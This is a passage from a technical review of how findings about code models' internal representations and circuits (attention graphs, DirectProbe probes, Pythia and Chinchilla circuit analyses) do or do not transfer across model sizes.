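The models preferred `print(len(x))`, which would be right in almost any other program. Here the two functions are swapped, so `len(x)` displays the list and returns `None`. The program then stops with an error because `print` can't take the length of `None`.

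The researchers built 1,000 such examples from functions on GitHub and compared the probabilities that models gave to the correct and incorrect bodies. Every model preferred the incorrect body every time. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, which were trained mainly on ordinary text, larger models preferred it more strongly, with correlations between size and error of 0.94 for OPT and 0.97 for GPT-3. Size made little difference in the two CodeGen families trained on code, where the correlations were 0.46 and 0.10 and neither was statistically significant. The paper's title therefore describes the text models better than the code models.

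Memorisation may have contributed. The incorrect body was always the original code from GitHub, so a model might have seen it during training, and larger models memorise more. If so, the effect of size should have been strongest in CodeGen, which had seen the most code, but it wasn't.

The researchers also showed both versions to chat models and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude models of the time chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and the larger one did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. All of these models are more than three years old, so these results can't show whether current models still fail. Reasoning models have a better chance, since they can note the swap before they write any code.

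Repeating the experiment on a current open-weight model would take very little computation, because it requires only the probabilities of two bodies per example. At 300 tokens each, the 2,000 sequences would take a 32-billion-parameter model about three minutes on one GPU, under the same assumptions as the compute estimates for CodeQ. Researchers could then run CodeQ on the same examples. If the swap led the model to assign the correct body a higher probability, the rationale for the first function name should usually include part of the line that swaps the names. If the rationales rarely included any of that line, something else probably led to the correct choice.

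## Attention and hidden states in code models up to 3.7 billion parameters

Renaming variables or reversing conditions shows how a model's output responds to a change, but not how the model represents a program internally. In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) compared attention weights and hidden states in code models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They concluded that models with billions of parameters encode significantly less information about code than those with a few hundred million. If they are right, a finding about how a small model represents syntax could be false for a larger model that writes better code.

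All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and the largest is small by current standards. The test data were 3,000 Python functions from the CodeSearchNet dataset, each under 500 tokens and with comments removed.

### Turning attention into a graph

For a program of n tokens, an attention head produces a table of n × n weights. Anand and colleagues turn the table into a graph by drawing an edge between two tokens wherever the weight exceeds a threshold. They then compare it with two graphs computed from the code itself:

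- The syntax graph links tokens that belong to the same small structure in the syntax tree.
- The data-flow graph links variables whose values depend on one another. In `total = price * count`, for example, it links `total` to `price` and `count`.

Precision is the share of the head's edges that also appear in the code's graph, and recall is the share of the code's edges that the head has. The F-score combines them:

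F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A fourth measure, edit distance, counts the edges one would have to add or remove to turn the head's graph into the code's graph.

Earlier studies mostly set the attention threshold at 0.3. To illustrate its effect, suppose the line `def area(width, height):` is followed by 41 more tokens, and the other seven tokens on the line count as related to `def`. In this invented example, an encoder head assigns attention weights from `def` of 0.40 to `area`, 0.12 to `(`, 0.08 to `width`, 0.07 to `height`, 0.06 to `)`, 0.04 to the colon and 0.03 to the comma. On the next line, `return` gets 0.08, and the remaining 40 tokens get 0.003 each.

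| Threshold | Edges | Correct edges | Precision | Recall | F-score | Edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48 | 7 | 15% | 100% | 0.25 | 41 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 71% | 0.77 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 14% | 0.25 | 6 |

At a threshold of 0.3, the head looks perfectly precise, but only because a single edge is left. Recall is almost certain to be low because the attention weights for one token add up to one. However many related tokens there are, at most three weights can exceed 0.3, while up to nineteen can exceed 0.05.

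A head can also get high precision just by always attending to the next token, because two neighbouring tokens in Python are nearly always related unless a line break separates them. Anand and colleagues found that the heads with the best precision often did this. In CodeBERT, only 0.14% of all attention values exceed 0.3, while another 1.48% lie between 0.05 and 0.3. Anand and colleagues tried a range of thresholds on every head in several models, and 0.05 gave the highest F-score for most heads.

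With that threshold, the head with the best F-score in each layer found no more than 40% of the syntactic relations and about 55% of the data-flow relations. Larger models did no better than small ones.

They also divided tokens into identifiers (names of functions and variables) and syntactic tokens (keywords, operators, brackets). They conclude that models encode relations within each group but not between a syntactic token and an identifier, such as an `if` and the variable it tests. This would fit CodeQ's account of a model that follows syntax more than logic.

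Part of the evidence is a comparison with a reduced syntax graph, which keeps only the edges between syntactic tokens. A smaller edit distance to the reduced graph would be weak evidence, because dropping a set of edges from the full syntax graph reduces the distance whenever the attention head had found fewer than half of them. If the best heads find at most 40% of all syntactic edges, dropping almost any kind of edge should reduce the distance.

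### Why a fixed threshold may disadvantage larger models

Anand and colleagues support the value of 0.05 with plots for CodeBERT and CodeT5, which are both small models. That value may not suit larger models, and it may suit decoders least.

Decoders often put a large share of their attention on the first token of the input, whatever that token is. The largest model in the study, CodeGen with 3.7 billion parameters, is a decoder. If a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token and divides the rest equally among five related tokens, each gets 0.04, and at a threshold of 0.05 the head's recall is zero. A head that divides all its attention equally among the same five tokens gives each 0.20 and has perfect recall, although both heads weight the five tokens equally. Anyone repeating the test could drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights before applying the threshold.

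Picking one head per layer could also hide information. If a larger model splits a task across five heads, each may recover a different fifth of the relations. The best single head would then have a recall of 20%, even though the five together recover every relation. Measuring recall on the combined edges of all heads would show whether this happens, provided that precision stayed reasonable.

Even with a well-chosen threshold, an attention graph can't show that attention explains a model's behaviour. A token's contribution is its attention weight times its value vector, so a large weight on a short vector may contribute little. For example, a bracket with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06. A variable with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 3 contributes five times as much, 0.3, but the bracket would look more important in the attention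 graph. Beyond the first layer, a token's hidden state also contains information from other tokens, so attention to a bracket may be attention to information that an earlier layer stored there.

In *Redundancy and Concept Analysis for Code-trained Language Models*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) trace the dispute over attention to two opposing 2019 papers, one by Jain and Wallace and one by Wiegreffe and Pinter. They consider the dispute unresolved and recommend using attention only together with other methods. They also note that the results of most attention-based studies match poorly with what programmers consider important. This affects the wider case for CodeQ's finding, because one study they cite for the view that code models rely too heavily on tokens such as semicolons selected its tokens by attention.

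### Grouping pairs of hidden states

For hidden states, Anand and colleagues used a method called DirectProbe. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself instead of reading the answer from the model. DirectProbe avoids training a classifier:

1. It takes the hidden states of two tokens from the same layer and combines them into one vector.
2. It merges vectors that have the same label into clusters, as long as clusters with different labels don't overlap.
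3. It gives each new pair of tokens the label of the nearest cluster.

They used it on three tasks. In the first, the label is the number of steps in the syntax tree between a Python keyword and another token, from 2 to 6. In the second, the label is whether the two tokens are siblings, meaning that they belong to the same small structure. The third, the data-flow task, uses two variables, and the label is "comes from", "computed from" or no relation. Guessing would be right 20%, 50% and 33% of the time, respectively.

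The CodeT5+ family makes the most direct comparison possible, because it includes models of three nominal sizes. These are some of the accuracies for the last layer:

| Label | 220 million | 770 million | 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance of 2 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Not siblings | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| Computed from | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Whether accuracy declines with size therefore depends on the property. Each figure comes from roughly 260 to 300 test pairs, which gives a standard error of two to three points, so the small differences between the first two columns may be chance. The drops to 0.63 and 0.48 are too large to be chance. The data-flow results are less certain than they look because the printed rows for 770 million and 2 billion parameters are identical for every label, and one of them may be a copying mistake.

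### How CodeT5+ 2B was built

The apparent decline occurs between the models with 770 million and 2 billion parameters, but those two differ in much more than size. Wang, Le and colleagues (2023), in *CodeT5+*, trained the 220-million and 770-million versions from scratch, with the same design and data. They built the 2-billion version by joining two existing models, CodeGen-mono with 350 million parameters as the starting point for the encoder and CodeGen-mono with 2 billion for the decoder. They connected the two through a single new layer of 36 million parameters, froze most of the decoder, and trained only the encoder and the connection. The joined model also splits text into tokens differently from the smaller two.

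The row labelled "2B" may describe a network with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Anand and colleagues list the decoder separately, with results for its layers 16 and 32, and they use layer 10 as the middle of "2B". That implies a network of about 20 layers. CodeGen-mono has 20 layers at 350 million parameters and 32 at 2 billion, so "2B" is probably the encoder, although neither paper states this.

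If that reading is correct, the sharpest decline in the table has little to do with size. About half of the 770-million-parameter model's weights are in its encoder, so that encoder is roughly as large as the one in the joined model. If the 770-million row also describes an encoder, accuracy on "not siblings" fell by 33 points between two encoders of similar size that were trained differently.

The joined model's low scores are also a poor measure of its ability. Wang and colleagues report that it solved 24.2% of the HumanEval problems on the first attempt, compared with 15.5% for the 770-million-parameter version and 12.0% for the smallest. CodeGen-mono with 2 billion parameters solved 23.7% without an added encoder, so nearly all of the joined model's skill probably comes from its decoder.

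That leaves the 220-million-parameter and 770-million-parameter models as the only two in the family that are built alike. Accuracy does not consistently decline from the smaller model to the larger one. One of the three accuracies in the table falls by two points, and the other two rise by three and four.

### Middle layers and last layers

Anand and colleagues also give results for layers near the middle of each model, in a table where the second token in the syntax tasks can be of any kind.

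| Label, middle layer | CodeT5+ 220M | CodeT5+ 770M | CodeT5+ "2B" | Decoder of CodeT5+ 2B | CodeGen 3.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance of 2 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Siblings | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Not siblings | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Comes from | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Computed from | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| No data-flow relation | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.52 |

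Most of the gap between the smallest model and "2B" disappears here. On "not siblings", the gap is 7 points, compared with 30 in the last layer. When the second token has to be an identifier, the accuracies are lower (0.82 and 0.75), but the gap is still 7 points.

A plausible reason is that a decoder uses its final hidden state to score the next token, so that state needs to carry less information about the current one. Small models can show the same drop. UniXcoder, which is about the size of CodeBERT, scores 0.86 on a tree distance of 2 in layer 5, 0.77 in layer 9 and 0.41 in layer 12. A researcher who compared only last layers could conclude that UniXcoder encodes less syntactic information than CodeGen, which is about thirty times as large, but comparing middle layers would give the opposite result.

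Some of the decline remains in the middle layers, mostly in the two decoders. The task puts decoders at a disadvantage because their hidden states don't depend on later tokens. Anand and colleagues explain that the tree distance between `if` and `var1` is 2 in `if var1:` but 3 in `if var1 == var2:`. If the preceding code is the same, a decoder of any size produces the same hidden states for `if` and `var1` in both cases, so DirectProbe can't use them to distinguish the two distances. It can with an encoder, whose hidden states also depend on later tokens.

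From left to right in the table, accuracy hardly falls for siblings and "computed from", but it falls a great deal for unrelated pairs. DirectProbe apparently labels more unrelated tokens as related, which isn't what one would expect if the larger models had simply stopped encoding the relations. Unrelated pairs are more varied than related ones, so they may be harder to fit into a few clusters.

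Training also changes the results when model size is fixed. Anand and colleagues tested a second 220-million-parameter CodeT5+, the "bimodal" version for summarising and retrieving code. For keywords paired with identifiers, its accuracy on "not siblings" in layer 5 is 0.61, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary version. Fine-tuning CodeT5 for summarisation lowered its average accuracy across the five tree distances from 0.72 to 0.66 in the same layer. CodeQ's fine-tuning has a different purpose, but these figures are a good reason to run DirectProbe on both codeparrot-small and its compatible copy before assuming that the two represent code similarly.

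The claim that models "fail to encode" relations between syntactic tokens and identifiers also looks too strong. On these pairs, the middle layer of the 770-million-parameter CodeT5+ identifies siblings with an accuracy of 0.88 and non-siblings with 0.83. Both figures are below the 0.91 it reaches on pairs of all kinds, but well above the 0.50 expected from guessing.

### Probes of StarCoder and Code Llama

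Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, probed seven code models, and in a later revision these include StarCoder, Code Llama and CodeT5+. They call these three "large language models" and the other four (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder) "pre-trained models". Two of their four tasks concern syntax: whether two stretches of code are close in the syntax tree, and what role each token plays in it. The other two concern what the program does. One asks whether tokens are linked in one of three graphs:

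- the control-flow graph, which shows which statement can run after which
- the control-dependency graph, which shows which statements run only if some condition holds
- the data-dependency graph, which shows which statements use a value that another statement produced

The remaining task covers dependencies over long distances, such as a variable that the program declares early and uses much later.

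Ma and colleagues found that the large models did not generally outperform the small ones by much, and that the small ones were better at identifying the roles of tokens. This agrees with Anand and colleagues' finding that more parameters don't make code structure easier to read from hidden states. The two groups interpret this differently. Anand and colleagues write that larger models encode less, while Ma and colleagues write that syntax and semantics are hidden in the representations of large models and harder to observe. That leaves open the possibility that the information is present in a form their probes don't pick up. The second interpretation fits better with how well larger models perform.

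Both studies suggest that layers and architecture matter. In the large models, Ma and colleagues got better results from shallow layers than from deep ones. They also found a very large difference between the encoder and the decoder of CodeT5+, and suggest that an encoder represents the whole input while a decoder focuses on the next token. In decoders, tokens linked by control dependency received less attention than other tokens. A low attention score in a larger model may therefore be due to the model being a decoder.

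The findings conflict on whether models handle syntax or semantics better. Ma and colleagues found that their models did worse on semantic tasks than on syntactic ones, and worst on control flow. Anand and colleagues tested attention and found that models captured a larger share of data-flow relations than of syntactic ones. The difference may come from the tasks, since many data-flow edges connect two uses of the same variable, and a model can link those by matching their names, without following how the value moves through the program.

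An example from Ma and colleagues shows how much names matter in CodeBERT's vectors. They took a function that compares `a` with `b` in an `if` condition and later returns `a`, and measured the distances between the vectors for these tokens. In the syntax tree, the `a` in the condition is two steps from `b` and four from the returned `a`, but its vector is closer to that of the returned `a` (65.78) than to that of `b` (85.45). They also argue that the number of steps is a poor measure of syntactic closeness. In another of their examples, one parameter of a function is as many steps from the other parameter as from the `return` in the last line. If they are right, a model could understand syntax well and still do badly at recovering tree distance.

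### Redundant neurons and memorising probes

Sharma and colleagues analysed seven small models neuron by neuron, where a neuron is one number in a hidden state. Each model has 9,984 neurons (768 in each of 13 layers, counting the starting vectors as a layer), so the study can't compare model sizes. But it helps explain how a probe's accuracy could fall as models get larger, even if they lose no information.

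For several tasks, the researchers trained classifiers on all the neurons and then on small selections of them. In most cases they could remove over 95% of the neurons with little or no loss of performance.

| Model and task | All 9,984 neurons | Selected neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, classes of Java tokens | 88.6% | 90.1% with 299 |
| CodeBERT, detecting defects | 64.0% | 65.2% with 99 |
| CodeBERT, detecting duplicated code (F-score) | 0.805 | 0.798 with 19 |
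| RoBERTa, detecting defects | 48.4% | 57.0% with 9 |

Accuracy sometimes rose after Sharma and colleagues removed neurons, most clearly for RoBERTa. They suggest that the removed neurons added noise, though they warn that the small selections left may rely on spurious cues. If noise is the reason, larger models should be harder to probe, because their hidden states contain more numbers irrelevant to any one task. Two joined CodeBERT vectors have 1,536 numbers, while two from the 2-billion-parameter CodeGen decoder have 5,120. Anand and colleagues used the same number of training pairs for every model, about 2,400 for the sibling task. DirectProbe uses distances across all of these numbers, so irrelevant ones could push a pair closer to the wrong cluster.

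Sharma and colleagues also measured how much of a probe's accuracy comes from memorising tokens. They assigned each kind of token a random class and trained the probe to predict it. With CodeBERT, the probe scored 99% on the real classes and 77% on the random ones, which it could only have learned by memorising them. After they removed tokens that always have the same class, such as equals signs, the scores fell to 86% on the real classes and 15% on the random ones.

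Even the filtered task requires little knowledge of code. RoBERTa, which was trained only on English, scored 85.9%, higher than both CodeGPT models and UniXcoder. A probe using only UniXcoder's starting vectors scored 94.5%, compared with 84.0% using all layers together. Those vectors contain no information about the surrounding code, so the probe was mostly recognising the tokens themselves. Ma and colleagues found that small models did better than large ones at a similar task, labelling each token's syntactic role, but this might only mean that small models preserve the current token's identity more clearly.

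Random labels and an English-only model would be useful controls for DirectProbe too, since it also learns its clusters from labelled examples. Another check would be to run DirectProbe on only the same number of neurons from each model, selected using separate data. If the 2-billion-parameter decoder then scored as well as the smaller models on "not siblings", its original score would reflect how hard it is to read the information from so many numbers, and the claim that larger models encode less would lose much of its support.

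## Attention heads and circuits across model sizes

The CodeT5+ results are little help in isolating the effect of size because Wang and colleagues built the largest model in that family differently from the other two. A series of models designed to differ mainly in size avoids most of this problem. The best known is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, with models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained the models in the main series on the same text in the same order and saved 154 checkpoints of each, so researchers can compare two sizes at the same point in training.

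Pythia models are general language models, and researchers have tested them mostly on English, so the results bear on code models only indirectly.

Even these models differ in shape as well as size, as figures from Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show:

| Pythia model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads in total | Connections between components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
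| 70 million | 6 | 8 | 48 | 1,324 |
| 160 million | 12 | 12 | 144 | 11,467 |
| 410 million | 24 | 16 | 384 | 80,581 |
| 1 billion | 16 | 8 | 128 | 10,009 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 16 | 384 | 80,581 |

The model with 1 billion parameters has a third as many attention heads as the one with 410 million, so a finding that depends on the number of heads may not scale with parameter count.

### Four simple tasks

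Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They chose four tasks that even small models can mostly learn:

| Task | Prompt | Correct continuation | Change in the altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | The second "John" becomes "Mary" |
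| Pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | A woman's name replaces "Paul" |
| Greater than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | Any number above 32 | The first year ends in 01 |
| Verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "keys" becomes "key" |

Each prompt has an altered version that calls for a different answer. The researchers used these pairs to find which connections between attention heads and MLPs matter for the task. A connection matters if replacing its value with the one from the altered prompt changes the output. Testing every connection separately would take too long in a large model, so they used EAP-IG, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. They then looked for the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others carried values from the altered prompt.

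For the indirect-object task, performance is the score (before softmax) of "Mary" minus the score of "John". Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 15 and "John" 12. The difference of 3 makes "Mary" e³, or about 20, times as probable as "John". A circuit would have to keep a difference of at least 2.4, making "Mary" about 11 times as probable.

The circuit that Tigges and colleagues found works in three steps:

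1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to the word after it, "and", because their usual function is to continue repeated sequences.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and raise the score of "Mary". Copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John", the repeated name.

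The `area` function from the introduction to code models has a similar structure. After `def area(width, height):` and `return width *`, `width` has appeared twice and `height` once, and the likely continuation is `height`. A code model might use the same kinds of heads to predict it. This is only a guess, though the Pythia results make it a reasonable one. Researchers could test it by comparing this prompt with one that ends in `return height *`.

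### What stayed the same and what changed

Tigges and colleagues tested whether other models used the same three steps by measuring how much of each step's effect came from heads of the expected types. The share was above 70% for the last step and generally above 50% for the other two, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters and throughout training once the circuit had formed. The algorithm therefore seems largely the same at all these sizes. But at some steps, up to half of the effect may come from other heads, which could work differently in each model. The researchers made this detailed comparison only for the indirect-object task.

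The timing was also similar across model sizes. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models may learn the most common tasks first. This could explain the similar timing, because all Pythia models saw the same mix of text. If so, two code models trained on different data could learn the same skill at different times.

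Individual heads changed much more, even within one model. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, so performance stayed stable. A claim about a particular head could thus be false for a later checkpoint of the same model, let alone for a larger model. Larger models kept more of the same components from one checkpoint to the next.

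The types of heads involved also differed slightly. The circuit included duplicate-token heads in the larger models but not in the 160-million-parameter one. In GPT-2, where researchers first described this circuit, copy-suppression heads lowered the score of the correct name, but in Pythia they helped by lowering the score of the wrong one.

Circuits tended to contain more components in larger models, partly because more heads had the same role. This supports the idea that a function performed by one head in a small model may be spread over several in a large one. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.9 for the greater-than task, 0.72 for indirect objects and verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. But each correlation uses only one average per model, and Pythia has only six models in this range. With six data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant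 at the 5% level, so only the greater-than result is significant.

### Previous-token heads in 36 models

Tigges and colleagues had one training run at each size, so they couldn't tell how much two runs of the same size would differ. Trott could, because his study of previous-token heads included nine seeds at each of four sizes. He scored each head h on a sentence of n tokens with

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

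where A_h(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to the token before it. If a sentence has four tokens and the three relevant weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the head scores 0.7. A head that spread its attention equally over all available tokens would still score about 0.14 on a sentence of 20 tokens.

During training, the correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the scores began to rise slightly earlier and rose more steeply. They also peaked higher, possibly in part because Trott used the highest-scoring head in each model. The 410-million-parameter model has 384 heads and the 70-million-parameter model has 48, so the larger model's best head would probably score higher even if its heads weren't otherwise different.

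Trott found only broad trends in where heads sit in the model. Heads in later layers attended less to the previous token on average, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. When Trott compared each head's attention to the previous token with its attention to the current token, the timing results held but the position results did not. Researchers who claim that a head "sits in the middle of the model" should check that the claim doesn't depend on how they measured it.

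### Five ways in which two mechanisms can correspond

Trott's five respects make it easier to say what the Pythia studies established. The table applies them to name-mover heads where possible.

| Respect | What would correspond | Evidence from Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Both models have heads that copy the remaining name | Present from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Development | The heads form after similar amounts of training | Between 2 and 8 billion tokens |
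| Position | The heads are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Limited consistency for previous-token heads |
| Relations | The heads receive information from the same kinds of heads | S-inhibition heads feed name movers at all sizes tested |
| Geometry | The heads occupy similar regions of weight or activation space | Not tested in either study |

Trott considers a shared function the minimum for calling two mechanisms the same. He argues that even if it were also sufficient, comparing them in other respects would still be informative, because two heads that do the same job and develop alike are more likely to be alike in further ways.

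A more practical objection is that automated tools may soon find circuits in any new model, so nobody would need to generalise from an old one. Trott answers that researchers would still need a theory to make sense of the results. For open code models the objection is partly right, because rerunning an analysis is safer than extrapolating. The objection doesn't apply to closed models, for which findings from open models are the best evidence available.

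Trott also responds to the complaint that previous-token heads are too simple, arguing that if generalisation failed for them, it would be unlikely to succeed for other mechanisms. Success is therefore less informative than failure would have been, since a mechanism for following nested conditions could still differ completely between models. He answers the objection that some researchers only want to describe individual models by saying that most of the field is looking for general claims. He accepts that few models come with several seeds and checkpoints, but says this makes the question harder to study, not less important.

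### Different circuits for the same computation

Researchers often treat a difference between two circuits as a sign that the models work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption on five Pythia models with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten other words and the first five again, then has to predict the target. A code model faces a similar problem when it completes a long variable name that appeared earlier in the file.

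The researchers used words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control set. They drew three separate sets of examples for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits across the five models. They found each circuit with ACDC, a method that goes through the connections one by one and removes those that hardly affect the output.

Circuits for rare and common words looked different, which could mean the model had specialised. To test this, the researchers started with only the connections that appeared in all five conditions, then added those found for just one frequency band and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others. In the table, overlap is the Jaccard similarity between two circuits' connections, and gains are in percentage points.

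| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160 million | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410 million | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues use the term "phantom specialisation" for circuits that look specialised when there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things. In models above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

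The tests can detect real specialisation. The researchers also trained small transformers to copy a word under one cue and recall a memorised answer under another, and the circuits for copying and recall differed in both structure and function.

This study compared inputs within each model, but its results also call for caution in comparisons between sizes. Two circuits from the 1.4-billion-parameter model had an overlap of only 0.39 even when the words came from the same band, so a difference between one circuit from a small model and one from a large model is poor evidence that the models use different mechanisms. Repeated circuits also overlapped less in the larger models, which may look less consistent simply because they have more ways to do the same computation.

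Researchers can test a circuit on other inputs within the same model, but they can't move it into a model of another size because the heads don't correspond one to one. Instead, they have to compare the roles of heads, as Tigges and colleagues did, or fit a map between the two models' hidden states.

The method used to find circuits can also make them appear to grow with model size. Tigges and colleagues used EAP-IG. On the copying task, an EAP-IG circuit needed 1.5 times as many connections as the ACDC circuit to recover at least half of the model's accuracy in the smallest model, and 5 times as many in the largest. If EAP-IG also becomes less efficient with model size on other tasks, that could explain part of the growth in circuit size they found.

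A common shortcut in testing circuits is to keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, including connections that aren't in the circuit. For the connections shared by all conditions, the shortcut raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest. It could therefore make a large model's circuit look nearly complete when the circuit is missing most of what the model needs.

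### When the small model cannot do the task

In the copying study, the 70-million-parameter model behaved differently from the four larger models. Its accuracy was 30% on the rarest words in the main comparison and 67% on the most common, while the larger models scored at least 92.9% in every frequency band. In the larger models, circuits for rare words were slightly bigger than circuits for very common ones. In the smallest model they were smaller, with 29.4% of all connections compared with 31.7%. A prediction based only on the smallest model would have gotten the direction of this difference wrong for all the others.

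Tigges and colleagues left the same model out of their comparison of algorithms because it never learned the indirect-object task. An analysis tool will still return a circuit for a model that fails a task, but that circuit can't show how a successful model works.

A model can also fail a task even when it has the required knowledge. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on four-option multiple-choice questions. They scored the models separately on the letter of the correct answer and on its text.

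| Chinchilla model | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing on the four-option multiple-choice questions would be right 25% of the time. The 7-billion-parameter model knew some of the answers but couldn't match them to their letters, so it probably had no working circuit for that step. Lieberum and colleagues think this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the step is inherently hard. A smaller model that had seen more of them might have managed it. Researchers should therefore check whether a model can do the task instead of relying on a minimum size.

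Claims based on CodeQ need to be checked against the model's accuracy on the specific predictions they cover. Codeparrot-small solves few whole problems, but many single tokens, such as the colon after a condition, are easy to predict. Its rationales for those tokens may be a fair guide to larger models. If it can't choose the right branch after a reversed condition, its rationales there are evidence about how it fails, and a larger model that succeeds may well rely on different tokens.

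One remedy is to compare models only on examples that all of them handle. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did something similar for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things. It compared four open models, including Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, first on examples selected for each model and then on the 3,076 examples that passed the selection for all four. On the shared examples, every model still had a circuit that met the study's standard for preserving its behaviour. For Qwen, 8,594 of the 8,836 connections in the new circuit were also in the original one. However, shared examples tend to be easy, so this approach can't show how a larger model handles problems that only it can solve.

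### A circuit in a model with 70 billion parameters

Lieberum and colleagues also looked for the circuit that lets the largest Chinchilla model choose the right letter. Most circuit research in 2023 used much smaller models, and it was unclear whether the techniques would work at this size, but three of them did.

Logit attribution measures how much each component adds to the model's final scores. To isolate the choice between letters, the researchers subtracted the average contribution to A, B, C and D from the contribution to the correct letter. For example, if a head adds 2.0 to the score of A, the correct answer, and 0.4 to each other letter, the average is 0.8 and the head's net effect on A is 1.2.

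Thirty-two of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 13 of its 80 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive net effect. The researchers used activation patching, which replaces a component's output with its output on another prompt. Patching in all 45 components' outputs from a prompt with a different correct answer recovered almost all of the model's performance on that answer. Plots of attention weights showed that some of the heads attended strongly to the correct letter, and the researchers called these correct-letter heads.

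The researchers only partly explained how these heads work. They could reduce each of a head's vectors to three dimensions without losing performance on ordinary questions. The query and key vectors seemed to encode a position in a list, such as "third item", which would let a head find the letter C. When the researchers replaced A to D with random letters, this account explained only part of the heads' behaviour. They also could not satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct effects mattered much less when patched individually.

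The study is good evidence that interpretability methods transfer to a model with 70 billion parameters. It provides much less evidence about whether findings transfer, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task and so had no comparable circuit. It also focused on the last components in the circuit and left how the model retrieves knowledge for later work.

### Newer open models

Circuit searches are now fairly easy to run on new open models, at least small ones. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit, applied EAP-IG to six families of models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, without tuning the method for any family. Each run took about 1.5 to 6 minutes.

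It is less clear whether the circuits are alike. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared Pythia with Qwen2.5 and found that attention design mattered more than the number of parameters. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values, while each head in Pythia has its own. Qwen2.5's circuits were more stable than Pythia's and were concentrated in fewer components. The models also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of attention design.

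In Qwen2.5 models above a certain size, circuits for recalling facts collapsed to a single bottleneck, so larger models do not always spread a task over more heads. Like Pythia, Codeparrot-small has separate keys and values for each head, so findings about where Codeparrot-small's computations happen may not hold for models with grouped-query attention, whatever their size.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) found that circuits also differed between architectures at around 1 billion parameters. But in all three models it examined, induction and previous-token heads formed within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. Two billion tokens is about 0.7% of Pythia's training, so similar timing may extend beyond the Pythia family. The paper suggests that circuits from one 70-billion-parameter model might not transfer to another, but this is conjecture because it tested no models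 near that size.

There is some evidence about features, the patterns that make up a hidden state, in larger open models. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features out of thousands. In Gemma 3 27B, English sentences and their reworded Russian versions had an average feature overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The general pattern was the same in the 1B and 12B versions and in Llama 3.1 8B.

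The labels language models wrote for these features were less reliable. In Gemma 3 27B, features failed to respond to their labelled meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English. Similarly, a feature labelled "loop condition" based mostly on Python examples could fail to respond to loop conditions in a less common programming language.

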